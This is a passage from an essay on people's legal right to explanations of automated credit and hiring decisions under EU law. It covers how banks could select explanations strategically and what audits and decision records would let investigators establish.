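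National courts had often allowed people less. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the overall weights of the factors across all cases, and that an Austrian court took a similar position. Overall weights would show this applicant that the bank deducts points for her district, but they wouldn't reveal the repaid debt. In a more complex model, they might not even describe her case, since income could carry half the weight overall while credit history decided a particular application. The Court's adviser in the SCHUFA case recommended explaining both the overall weights and the reasons for the individual result. This seems right, because the overall weights make it easier to spot an unfair rule, and the individual reasons make it easier to spot a wrong fact.

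### Article 86 and its uncertain start

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including many in employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

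It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A company could therefore argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and the amended text doesn't settle the point.

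According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed sections take effect will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Organisations that use systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. For loans, Górski argues, the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. It entitles consumers to a clear explanation whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision isn't fully automated. BEUC likewise argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR provides the right. Article 86 will therefore matter most to someone like Nora if a recruiter reads the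 software's recommendation and then makes a real decision, because the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions wouldn't cover her.

BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants official guidelines that connect explanations to complaints. An explanation would have to contain enough information for people to recognise a possible breach of the law, and a company that thought it owed no explanation would have to say why within a short deadline. This would help the loan applicant. The credit directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. The record of the repaid debt isn't accurate, and the district may not be relevant, but she can object to them only if she knows the lender used them.

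### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. When an engineer debugs a model for her company, both she and the company want the most informative explanation. But a bank that expects an applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

The bank can choose an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so several explanations can be equally defensible. The bank chooses the explanation method and its settings, the people it compares the applicant with, and the model itself. Attribution methods often disagree, and an outsider can rarely prove that the bank should have used a different one.

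The bank can choose among many counterfactuals even when the data are simple. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person in the German credit data, which describe each person by 20 features. The choice of model also affects which counterfactuals are available. On a set of breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had none, although it was about as accurate. A bank using a model with no single-feature counterfactuals could truthfully tell an applicant that moving to another district would not have been enough by itself.

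Another test on the cancer data compared SHAP scores from a classifier that was 96% accurate with scores from the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. The two sets of scores were hard to tell apart, so someone who saw only the scores could hardly have known whether the model had learned anything.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations. This goes a little too far, because a bank and its applicants share some interests. A bank that refuses a good customer over a debt she has repaid loses money too, so it has some reason to help her find the mistake, though much less reason to mention the district.

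An explanation can also become evidence against the company that gave it. In the Austrian case, the company's assessment led the phone operator to refuse a customer, but the company later disclosed a very good score for that customer. The Vienna court cited this contradiction as a sign that the company's information was wrong. One person will seldom find such a contradiction, but a consumer organisation that collected explanations from thousands of applicants could look for them systematically.

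### Taking the choice away from the bank

A regulator could require banks to report every single change that would have reversed a decision, which would include the district in the loan example. Or it could require banks to select counterfactuals at random. If five of an applicant's 100 counterfactuals mention the district, a bank that chooses freely can avoid showing any of them. Three drawn at random would include at least one about 14% of the time, so several refused applicants who compared their explanations would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

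The bank would still choose the model. If it chose one like the random forest, the list of single changes could be empty. A regulator could limit that choice by requiring a model that people can read directly, which Bordt and colleagues recommend where society isn't willing to leave the company any discretion. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this when the parties have opposing interests.

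Independent access to the model is a stronger remedy. An examiner could take 1,000 refused applications from the affected districts, change only the district, and run them through the bank's model again. If the model now approved 90 of them, the examiner would know that the rule had made a difference and to whom. Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner with this access should ignore the bank's explanations.

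They admit that such tests can resemble explanation methods, and the result could serve as an explanation for each of the 90 applicants. But here the examiner chose the question, not the bank. If the model also used the distance to the nearest branch, changing the district alone might show no effect, even though distance had the same effect on decisions. The examiner also needs time and expertise, and must know that the bank has supplied the model it actually uses.

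With full access to the code and training data, an examiner could check whether the bank had tampered with its explanation software, or retrain the model with different settings. According to Górski, the AI Act allows market surveillance authorities to obtain source code. But even with complete access, an examiner couldn't tell which of several defensible explanations is correct. The training data also contain other people's private information, which is a good reason to give the data to a regulator or court instead of the applicant.

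Górski would instead ask the bank for a justification. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to report which neurons fired during the trial. The judge also can't simply say that an expert witness decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard, because weights and formulas mean little to most customers.

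A justification would be easier to read, and a court could judge whether the reasons were good enough. But it wouldn't solve the problem of opposed interests. A bank's lawyers could write a respectable justification about the applicant's income and debts without mentioning her district. A justification is therefore safest when somebody independent can also test what the model does.

### What an investigator needs from the record

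Investigators usually examine a decision long after it was made. If the loan applicant complains two years after her refusal and the bank has retrained its model every quarter, an explanation computed now would describe the eighth model since the one used to refuse her. The table shows what investigators could establish from different records made at the time of the decision.

| Record | What it could establish in her case |
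|---|---|
| Log | When the bank refused her, and whether an employee opened the file |
| Stored input | The bank counted debts of €8,000 when she owed €3,000 |
| Model version | The cut-off was 38, and the district cost her six points |
| Ability to rerun the case | She scores 39 with the debt corrected and 40 with another district |
| Stored explanation | The bank told her only about her income |

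Investigators can find the wrong debt from the stored input alone, but they need the old model to find out whether the mistake changed the outcome. The stored explanation is evidence of how the bank treated her, which may matter to a court, but it doesn't establish why the bank refused her.

The expert appointed by the Vienna court asked for similar records, including the customer's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that the customer could check the answers, the expert also asked for scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A formula can still be good evidence for an investigator, even though the Court of Justice didn't consider it a good explanation for a customer.

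These records have to exist before anyone complains. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a log as a record of certain program actions, made immediately before or after they happen. They count creating and storing logs among the costs of explanation, and think that investigating a serious accident would probably also require the source code, training data and test data. The ability to rerun a case may be the most expensive thing to preserve, because it requires keeping the old model, the software around it and any outside data it consulted. If the system's answers vary at random, investigators would have to run the same case many times and compare how often each answer appeared.

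Investigators in the 1988 inquiry into the USS Vincennes could rule out a faulty altitude reading without an account of the combat system's reasoning, because the system had recorded the airliner's altitude correctly. They could then look for the mistake among the crew. The recorded data were less help in determining why the crew took the airliner for a fighter, or how much each mistake had influenced the captain.

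Investigators would learn less from recorded data alone if the inquiry involved a machine learning system. Suppose a drone's detector had labelled a farm truck as military. The log and the stored image would prove that the detector was wrong, but not why. To find out why, investigators would have to change parts of the image, such as the cargo bed or the shadows, and rerun the same version of the detector. A heatmap could help them choose which part to change first, but they could run the test only if somebody had kept that version.
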